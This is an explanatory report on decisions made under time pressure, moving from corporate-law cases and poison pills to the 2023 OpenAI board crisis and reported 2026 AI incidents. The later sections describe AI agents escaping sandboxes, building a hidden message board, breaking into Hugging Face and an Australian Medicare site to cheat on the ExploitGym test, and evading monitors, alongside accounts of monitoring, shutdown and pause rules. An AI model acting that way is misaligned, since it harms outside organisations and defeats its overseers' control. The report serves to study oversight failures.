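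On Thursday Pritzker demanded an answer by Sunday evening. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday and told almost nobody what it was about. He informed his senior managers an hour beforehand, and nearly all of them opposed the sale. He spoke to the directors for 20 minutes. They had no documents, and he did not tell them that he had suggested the price himself or how he had arrived at it. Romans said that $55 was at the low end of the fair range, but nobody asked him why or requested his study. After two hours the board approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

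Holders of 69.9 per cent of the shares later voted for the sale, but some shareholders sued. In January 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled three to two in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* that the directors had been grossly negligent. Justice Horsey wrote that they had sold the company after two hours' consideration, without notice and without any emergency. They still had 36 hours before Pritzker's deadline, and could have adjourned until later that day, asked Romans for a valuation, telephoned the company's investment bank or requested more time.

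The directors replied that $55 was far above the market price of $38. Horsey answered that the directors themselves believed the market undervalued the company, so they could not judge its worth from the market price. The directors also argued that they had reconsidered the sale later, with more time. But on 8 October, after managers had threatened to resign, the board approved changes to the agreement without seeing them. The written version arrived two days later and restricted the company's freedom to seek a better offer in ways Van Gorkom had not described. Pritzker's September deadline had already passed, so it cannot explain why the directors again approved something they had not read.

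### The case against the ruling, and the law that followed

The law professor Daniel Fischel called the ruling "surely one of the worst decisions in the history of corporate law". Macey and Miller set out the main objections in *Trans Union Reconsidered* (1988). The directors were experienced, had no improper motive and obtained a price that the shares had never approached. Future boards could also protect themselves easily by paying an investment bank to call the price fair and by keeping minutes that recorded a long discussion, though neither would guarantee a better decision.

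Macey and Miller think the underlying problem in the case was bids with very short deadlines. A board facing such a bid may lose a generous offer if it refuses, and gives up the chance of a higher one if it accepts. The ruling in effect gave every later board more time to decide, because directors could tell a bidder that they needed time to get a valuation, without much fear that shareholders would sue them if the bidder left. Macey and Miller still think the costs probably outweighed the benefits, because managers could use the extra time to defeat bids that shareholders would have welcomed.

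Pritzker's brother Robert disputed the court's account of the deadline. In *Roundtable Discussion* (Carney, Jacobs and colleagues, 2001), he said that the one-week timetable was entirely Van Gorkom's idea and that he would have liked longer to study the company. He was recalling events from two decades earlier and had not conducted the talks himself. If he was right, the directors had even less reason to hurry, since their own chairman had chosen the deadline.

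He also argued that the price had proved correct, because an investment bank with $5 million in commission at stake searched for months without finding a better one. But the search was an imperfect test of the price, because General Electric's finance arm would not bid unless Trans Union first cancelled its agreement with Pritzker, and Pritzker refused.

The directors settled for $23.5 million, less than $2 per share. Their insurance covered only $10 million, and the Pritzker family paid most of the rest. According to Richards, Layton & Finger (2020), a Delaware law firm, fear of similar rulings caused a crisis in directors' insurance. In 1986 the Delaware legislature responded with Section 102(b)(7), which lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for breaching their duty of care. The state extended a narrower version to senior officers in 2022, as Jones Day explains in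 *Delaware Authorizes 102(b)(7) Exculpation of Senior Officers* (2022).

Such clauses are now standard. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)*, a set of teaching notes, describes the case as the only one in which Delaware courts made directors with no conflict of interest pay damages for carelessness, and describes the same outcome as unlikely on the same facts today. Judges can still block a careless deal before it closes. In 1974 a Delaware court stopped a $480 million sale of an oil and gas business that directors had approved in a couple of hours, even though their company needed cash and an energy crisis gave them a real reason to act fast.

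### How a poison pill works

In the 1980s, some bidders pressured shareholders, as well as directors, to decide quickly. Suppose a company's shares are worth $50 each if it stays independent. A bidder offers $55 for the first 51 per cent and says it will later force out the remaining shareholders at $40. Shareholders would receive an average of $47.65 a share, so as a group they lose by selling. But anyone who refuses while the others sell will get $40, so everyone has a reason to sell, much as depositors have a reason to withdraw their money in a bank run.

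The lawyer Martin Lipton invented the takeover defence known as the *poison pill*. The board gives every shareholder a right that is almost worthless until somebody acquires more than a set percentage of the company, often 15 per cent, without the board's approval. Every other shareholder may then buy new shares at a steep discount.

Take a company with 100 million shares trading at $50. A buyer has acquired 15 million, just enough to trigger the pill, and the holders of the other 85 million may buy one new share at $25 for every share they own. If they all do, they pay the company $2.125 billion. The company is then worth $7.125 billion, divided among 185 million shares.

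| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in existence | 100 million | 185 million |
| Value of one share | $50 | $38.51 |
| Buyer's share of the company | 15% | 8.1% |
| Value of the buyer's shares | $750 million | $578 million |

The buyer loses $172 million and almost half of its voting power. The other shareholders gain that $172 million, so they will gladly use their rights. One lawyer who had drafted about a dozen pills called the pill "the nuclear weapon of corporate governance", and nobody expects one to be triggered. Open Casebook's *Moran v. Household International (Del. 1985)* records that in 30 years only one bidder dared to trigger a pill, which had an unusually low threshold of 5 per cent. Exercising the rights caused so much administrative trouble that trading in the company's shares had to stop.

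A board can normally cancel the rights for a token payment, so a bidder has to persuade the directors or get shareholders to replace them. Replacing them can take a long time at a company with a *staggered board*, where shareholders elect only a third of the directors each year. A hostile bidder needs to win two annual elections to gain a majority.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the poison pill in November 1985, ten months after the Trans Union ruling. Household International had adopted one before any bidder appeared, and the SEC supported the shareholders who challenged it, according to the court's opinion in *Moran v. Household International, Inc.* The judges held that Delaware law allowed a board to issue the rights that make up a pill. *Practical Lessons to Be Learned Concerning Poison Pills* notes that the judges also promised closer scrutiny of a board that refused to withdraw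 a pill when a real offer arrived, but left the limits largely undefined.

Macey and Miller thought Household's board had debated the poison pill no more carefully than Trans Union's had debated the sale. But Household's directors had received a written summary beforehand and heard a colleague argue against the plan. They could also cancel the pill, whereas Trans Union's directors had agreed to sell the whole company.

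### Airgas, Twitter and Williams

In 2010 Air Products, an industrial gas company, offered $60 a share for its rival Airgas. The Airgas board refused and kept its poison pill in place. Air Products raised its offer to $70 a share, or $5.9 billion in total, and got three of its own nominees elected to the Airgas board. According to JD Supra, the board still unanimously called the bid inadequate.

In February 2011 Chancellor William Chandler upheld Airgas's poison pill, although he thought it had already served its purpose. Jones Day's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Poison Pill in Takeover Battle for Airgas* (2011) reports his view that the pill and the staggered board had given the company a full year to make its case to shareholders. He believed higher-court precedent prevented him from letting the shareholders decide at that point. Air Products withdrew, according to Davis Polk's *Delaware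 Court Declines to Pull Airgas Poison Pill*.

Air Liquide, a French company, agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share in November 2015. That was double the $70 offer the directors had rejected, while the wider American market had risen by about half since Chandler's ruling, so the directors seem to have been right about the value. This does not show that boards should have an unlimited veto. Shareholders who wanted to sell at $70 in 2011 could not, however well informed they were.

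On 14 April 2022 Elon Musk, who already owned about 9 per cent of Twitter, offered to buy the company for $54.20 a share and called it his best and final offer. The next day the board adopted a one-year poison pill with a 15 per cent trigger. Musk then lined up $46.5 billion in financing, and on 25 April the directors agreed to sell at his original price.

The pill did not raise the price of Twitter. But during those eleven days the directors had two banks assess the offer and negotiated an agreement that allowed Twitter to ask a court to make Musk complete the purchase. When Musk tried to withdraw in July, Twitter sued, and he completed the purchase in October at the agreed price. Lawyers can draft a standard pill in a day because they settled its terms long ago. Twitter's directors used the delay to do the work that Trans Union's directors had skipped.

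Williams, an American gas pipeline company, also had a standard pill ready, but its directors adopted a very different one. In March 2020 its share price fell to about $11, some 55 per cent below its January level, as Covid-19 spread and Saudi Arabia and Russia fought an oil price war. Charles Cogut, a director and retired takeover lawyer, proposed a pill with a 5 per cent trigger. It would protect managers for a year from *activists*, investors who buy shares to press for changes, although no activist was known to be buying Williams shares.

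The directors had some reason to fear that an investor would build a large stake unnoticed. Federal rules then gave investors ten days to disclose that they owned more than 5 per cent, and they could keep buying in the meantime. But McCormick (2021), in *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation*, described little deliberation. The board met for 75 minutes on 18 March and decided to adopt the plan without seeing a draft. The general counsel had recommended a second meeting at least a day later "to show appropriate consideration by the Board". That meeting lasted 40 minutes, and most directors admitted that they had not read the plan's key features until shareholders sued.

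The directors had missed that the plan could count two investors as one, even without an agreement between them, if they knowingly pursued the same goal and had done something as ordinary as attending a meeting. The directors had also missed that poor drafting made the exemption for passive investors much narrower than they intended.

In February 2021 McCormick blocked the plan because it was out of proportion to the threat. She held that directors could not protect shareholders from activists on the theory that shareholders would vote foolishly, and that even the fear of a sudden, secret purchase of shares did not justify restrictions this broad. By then the plan had about three weeks left of its one-year term and had already done most of what Cogut wanted.

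### Higher prices or safer managers?

Robert Comment and William Schwert found in *Poison or Placebo?* (1995) that companies with poison pills received higher takeover prices and that pills had not deterred many takeovers. The extra time a pill gives a board could raise the price by letting other bidders enter. A study cited by Macey and Miller found that shareholders gained about 29 per cent when one bidder competed for their company and 42 per cent when several did, though the companies that drew several bidders may have been more attractive to begin with.

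Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian reached a less favourable conclusion in a 2002 study of hostile bids from 1996 to 2000. The average target with an effective staggered board stayed independent 61 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for other targets. Shareholders whose company stayed independent usually ended up worse off than if it had accepted the bid, and higher prices in completed sales did not make up for this. The researchers estimated the loss to targets' shareholders at 8 to 10 per cent.

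The two findings are consistent if a short delay strengthens a board's bargaining position and a long one lets it avoid bargaining. Comparing companies with and without pills is difficult, though, because nearly any board can adopt one overnight and bidders have to allow for that.

### Five days at OpenAI

A board's own plans may also leave it little time to decide. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and would pause training in summer 2026, had a board of six in November 2023. The members were chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They governed a non-profit whose mission was to benefit humanity and which controlled the company that sold the products. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat.

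Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. When the outside directors asked for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. In it he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear if he had learned of them.

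On Friday 17 November, the four other directors dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that day.

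On Saturday 18 November, investors and employees pressed the directors to bring Altman back, and executives told them that the company would collapse without him. The directors also discussed a merger with a rival, Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever opposed the idea, and the talks ended quickly.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman came to the office to negotiate his return, but the talks failed. Murati wanted him back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he would hire Altman and Brockman and welcome their colleagues.

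**Monday 20 November.** More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, already the 22nd on the East Coast, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, joined D'Angelo on a new board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

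The directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for his replacement. Microsoft's offer gave employees somewhere to go together, and many also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

### What the review and the witnesses established

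The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety, security or finances. It concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him. It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and WilmerHale was working for the board that had replaced the one it was investigating.

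More came out at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he had helped to found, of abandoning its non-profit mission. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner said in video testimony that the directors had no single cause but acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported that Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said nobody had ever made clear to him what Altman had not been candid about.

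The directors had a serious complaint, which at least two senior executives supported, but they had not checked it. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. He said "it didn't occur to me" to check her accounts with the other people named in them. He testified that the process was rushed and that the directors were inexperienced in board matters. Trans Union's directors had also relied on one colleague's account, though they had 36 hours to check it, while OpenAI's directors had weeks.

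OpenAI's directors kept their plans secret because Altman, once he knew, could rally investors and staff against them before they voted. Every extra interview increased the risk of a leak. Kennedy's advisers in 1962 also had to work in secret, and they spent the week comparing options and preparing for the reaction. Without telling Altman early, OpenAI's directors could have drafted a fuller explanation, briefed Microsoft's leaders an hour before the announcement and made sure that their interim chief executive would support the decision.

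Better preparation might still have failed. Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that a company cannot reliably govern itself under the pressure of profit. Employees about to sell shares also had a strong reason to want Altman back, whatever the directors told them. But the directors lost the support of even Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. They could also have put Altman on leave while a law firm investigated. He might have fought that too, but the directors would have had only a temporary step to defend and more time to gather the facts that everyone was asking for.

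Leave can also help when a chief executive wants to go. Suppose a chief executive resigns after newspapers publish damaging reports about them. The directors then ask the government whether the reports raise a security concern, learn that they do not, and reinstate the chief executive two weeks later. If the directors had arranged leave while they waited for the answer, the chief executive would not have needed to resign and be reinstated.

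## OpenAI's training pause in summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI noticed its agents' behaviour eight days after the break-in began. It stopped training some of its most capable models for two weeks, and stopped again in September. The agents worked much faster than the people overseeing them, but their speed explains less of the failure than it seems to, because one team at OpenAI had seen agents misbehaving in May, more than six weeks before the break-in.

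### From 12 May to 21 July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, outlines the events, and the technical report released with it gives the times of many of them to the minute.

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sealed-off computing environments, where they are supposed to work alone and often without internet access. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible there. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for it. Over the following weeks agents used the store as a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

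Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not learn what this meant. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders correctly traced to agents using the store to communicate during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

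Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, closed the flaws it had found, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests on 7 July. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. By 8 July agents were online again and had built a new board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July they discovered that, after the attack, Hugging Face had replaced some of the credentials the agents had collected. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

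| Step | Lag | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents (12 May) to a team noticing (about 26 May) | 14 days | Missing monitoring |
| A team noticing to a security incident (5 July) | 40 days | Missing escalation |
| Tests restarting (7 July) to agents back online (8 July) | A day at most | Incomplete diagnosis |
| Agents back online to the alert (19 July) | 11½ days | Missing monitoring |
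| The alert to the first test runs stopping | 5 hours 34 minutes | No rule on when to stop |
| The alert to public disclosure (21 July) | 2 days | Investigation |

OpenAI took 68 days to get from the first message to stopping the tests. About 25 of those days passed because nobody was looking, and 40 because people who had seen something did not tell those who could act. The hurried restart in July also reflects this failure to pass on information. If leaders had known about the message board in May, they would have had reason to ask why agents were building it before allowing the tests to resume.

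The time available for a decision kept shrinking. In late May, OpenAI had 46 days until the break-in, enough time for a committee to deliberate. After the restart, it had about three days. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03, and by 14:43 the agents were reading 956 passwords and other secrets from OpenAI's research systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37.

OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misconduct. The company did not run them on these tests because it had concentrated them on work it considered riskier. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but it improved them using what it learned from this incident, so they ought to do well on it. An alert would not have been enough by itself, since the responders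 on 27 June had one, understood much of what was happening, and let the test continue.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI safety, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

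More than 50 agents found the message board within hours of the first message and sent over a thousand messages in total. Once the attack was under way on 11 July, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined it. Most were looking for clues about how ExploitGym scored their answers, so they could cheat on tasks they could not solve.

The attack faded on 12 July without anyone at OpenAI intervening. By then many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the agents that had coordinated it, and the attack had produced little that helped them cheat. It might have gone on for days if the test had had a longer time limit or the target had given the agents more of what they were looking for.

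Wijk and colleagues mostly studied the events of 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded earlier events in training, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies, and it allowed OpenAI to remove confidential information from what they published. The outside evidence therefore documents how fast the agents moved well, but offers little on why the company was slow. The main source for the missed warnings of May and June is OpenAI's own admission. A company has little reason to invent a failure like that, though it may leave others out.

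### The first pause

OpenAI had set conditions for stopping years earlier in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The policy ranks models by the harm they could do. In cybersecurity, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards.

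On 6 August, staff concluded that they could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the threshold. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as perhaps the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model over cyber risk.

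A stock exchange can calculate whether an index has fallen by 7 per cent, but someone has to judge whether a model meets a written description. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical. It did not reach that conclusion until it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, so waiting for certainty would have meant 25 more days under the old controls.

However, the threshold would probably not have prevented the July attack, because a rule based on capability does not catch a less capable model that nobody is watching. Astra took no part in the attack. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level below Critical.

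The pause was several separate stops. Right after the incident, OpenAI halted its leading models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then approved each kind of work separately. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype. It also suspended *reinforcement learning*, training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September. Work on customer products continued.

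According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company used the pause to isolate its research systems from each other and from the internet, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment (making models behave as intended). Monitoring now uses about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. OpenAI speaks of "great cost" but has given no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

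The pause was a holding measure, and Fisher's first condition for waiting applies to it. OpenAI could strengthen its defences with the training stopped, but it could not learn how the next model would behave without training something. So it did smaller training runs and tests while the largest one was paused, and used the results to decide when to resume. Kennedy's quarantine in 1962 worked similarly because it stopped the most dangerous step and left room to find out more.

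OpenAI decided for itself when it had learned enough. One of its tests gave models a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. That result is encouraging about Astra, but the agents that caused trouble in July and September ran on research models that OpenAI was using internally.

### Thirty minutes to prove an alarm false

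OpenAI also changed how its staff must respond to severe monitor alerts. The safety, security and research teams get a call at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the responders had asked whether there was enough reason to stop the test.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects false and missed alarms. Suppose the monitors raise 100 severe alerts, 4 of them real. In half an hour, the staff can rule out 72 of the 96 false alerts and confirm 1 of the 4 real ones.

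| Rule | Runs stopped | Needless stops | Real dangers left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only if staff confirm the danger | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Stop unless staff prove the alert false within 30 minutes | 28 | 24 | 0 |
| Stop automatically at once | 100 | 96 | 0 |

The 30-minute rule adds 24 needless stops and catches three more real dangers, so it is worth using if missing one danger is worse than eight needless stops. That is easy to argue when a needless stop only pauses a training run until the afternoon. A missile officer could not have used such a rule, because neither firing nor holding fire is a safe default.

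OpenAI says it aims to go further, to "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In the example, this adds 72 needless stops and saves half an hour in each of the 4 real cases. Half an hour can matter. On 11 July, Hugging Face's server first leaked confidential data at 04:38, and by 05:04 the agents had posted working credentials from it on their message board. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up the activity, so with the staff's 30 minutes the whole process can take an hour. That would have been too slow to stop the agents from posting the credentials, but it could still have prevented the attack if the monitors had reacted to the message board three days earlier.

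Neither rule helps with a danger that the monitors do not flag. OpenAI already warns customers that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks. If the monitors stop too much legitimate work, engineers will be tempted to make them less sensitive, as American exchanges raised their triggers after the trading halts of 1997. The monitors would then miss more dangers again, because of a setting that few people ever look at.

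The rule's wording also leaves a gap. The responders on 27 June knew that an authorised test had caused their alert, and someone in their position could honestly record a false alarm. The rule would work better if it required responders to judge whether the agents were doing only what their task allowed.

### September, and Anthropic's pause

Part of the new arrangements failed within weeks. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, and nobody halted the run by hand until two and a half hours later.

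If this alert counted as severe, the staff overran their half-hour limit by about two hours. An automatic switch may have made this delay more likely, since a person who acknowledges an alert can easily assume that the switch has already stopped the run. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their software in a similar way. OpenAI could guard against this by testing the switch regularly and requiring whoever answers the alert to confirm that the run has stopped.

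OpenAI announced its second pause on 25 September. It covered training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools, and the company said it would abandon the escaped model's training and start again. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer, for example by reposting public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI will resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expects to pause again.

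In its second pause, OpenAI took five days to go from the escape to a general halt. Before resuming, the company would validate its fixes and attack its own defences, but it set this test itself and judged the result.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had meanwhile paused some of its training. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) adds that Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the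 task and alerts a person. The person reviews the stop afterwards, an arrangement OpenAI is still working towards.

Both companies disclosed their first pauses after they had begun, and outsiders could not check their accounts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than case-by-case decisions, and thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

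### The argument over pacing

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had by then signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

In September Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects the replies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Others in the industry said that companies should improve their engineering instead of slowing down, with independent evaluators checking their work as auditors check accounts.

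These positions are closer in practice than they sound. The only definite step Amodei promised, and Altman matched, was to give outside evaluators permanent access on the same terms as employees. That may reveal problems sooner, but it does not delay any model.

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, published a brief on the July incident. As Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise it, engineers had seen unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until July. The panel warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems, and that today's safeguards may fail once AI systems can understand and plan around them. If that is right, a successful pause in 2026 is little evidence that the same method will work later.

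Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can say no, rather than how fast is too fast. They want each developer to name the person responsible for every consequential decision and to record who challenged it beforehand. They say a supervisor should have the authority to stop the work, and developers should publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it.

The clocks would show a backlog forming before it causes harm, like the one at the agency that received 12 files for every 10 it cleared. If a company finishes a new model every 60 days but its one checking team needs 90 days per model, it could close the gap by hiring a second team or building more slowly. It could also report a better number by shortening the check, so the published figure means little unless outsiders agree on what a check has to include.

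OpenAI's reforms meet some of these demands. They include a number, 30 minutes, and a stop, though the stop has proved inadequate in practice. They do not yet name a responsible person. The company's plan promises to settle who may pause a run and who may approve its restart, but it describes them as teams. A named person would have mattered most in late May, when nobody clearly had the job of deciding what the observation meant, and on 7 July, when the tests resumed without the facts that one team already had.

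People named as responsible for a decision may avoid any risk because they will have to answer publicly for a bad outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging whether the decision was reasonable when the person made it. That can be hard. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the Delaware judges meant to assess the process, but many critics thought they had punished a good result.

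### Can one developer slow down alone?

Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "Each company can slow its own pace of work. None can slow the others." They argue that a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its place and leave the world no safer. Anthropic used a similar argument in February 2026, when it withdrew an earlier pledge to pause, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

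Two companies paused part of their work for weeks that summer, while each was reportedly preparing to go public. This disproved the simplest version of the claim that competition makes it impossible to stop. But it is little evidence of whether a company would pause for six months, or would pause when a rival is about to take the lead.

Whether a company makes anyone safer by pausing alone depends on the danger. For accidents inside its own systems, a pause removes that company's share of the risk. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own computers, so halting the tests they were running in on 27 June would have prevented the attack, whatever Anthropic, Google or any Chinese company was doing.

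Delaying Astra does much less to reduce the dangers of capable models being widely available. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. If criminals can get such a model elsewhere, the delay holds them up only briefly. The claim is largely right about these dangers, and the case for coordination rests on it.

Antitrust law and rivalry with China both make coordination harder. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call has helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, because competitors who agree to produce less may be breaking the law. Anthropic has asked for a mechanism that is "lawful" as well as verifiable. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Amodei thinks the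 wish to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

Financial commitments also discourage pausing. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic's agreements to buy computing power in the eleven months to August 2026 may be worth up to $517 billion. Many of these agreements run for years, and a company that pauses still has to pay for its computers. It can use some of them for other work, as OpenAI did with monitoring and smaller experiments, so a short pause is cheaper than it looks.

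Rosenbacke and colleagues are more hopeful about first steps than about pauses. They examined fifty older safeguards, such as the referee and the second signature on a payment, and found that almost all began when one party adopted one rule without waiting for the rest. These examples suggest that the fifty are mostly rules that caught on. If so, the list leaves out rules that one party tried and dropped because nobody followed. Still, a developer gives up far less by publishing who can stop a training run than by stopping one.

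The pauses of 2026 may have spread in a similar way. Once OpenAI had disclosed one, Anthropic risked less by disclosing its own. But both companies' agents had just attacked real organisations, so each company had its own reasons to stop. A better test would be a case where one developer finds a serious problem and its rivals have not.

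## Government emergency powers over AI in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and resume their training. To force a developer to stop, a government would need legal authority. Officials would also first have to learn that something had gone wrong, and in 2026 they mostly depended on the companies to tell them.

### How Australia learned of a break-in

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had just failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government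 gave to parliament in November.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, so for most of the first 54 days nobody was looking for it. The company then had a record of the incident for about a month before it told anyone in Australia.

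OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the agency responsible, at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, at an address where the public can report security flaws. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", offered a briefing and wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. Staff first noticed the email on Friday afternoon, began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The weekend delayed the Australians by two days, whereas a weekend had helped American bank regulators in 2023.

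OpenAI reported its own agent's break-in through a channel meant for outsiders who spot a weakness in a website, and the agency treated the email as routine. If OpenAI had phoned the government's cyber security officials, ministers might have heard about the break-in that day.

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed. Three other government systems may also have been affected. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

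### What a reporting deadline can do

California, New York and the European Union have set deadlines for developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. Australia has no such law, although its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The last column below shows when a report would have been due if each rule had covered the Medicare breach and the reporting period had started on 12 August.

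| Rule | Time allowed | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 27 August |
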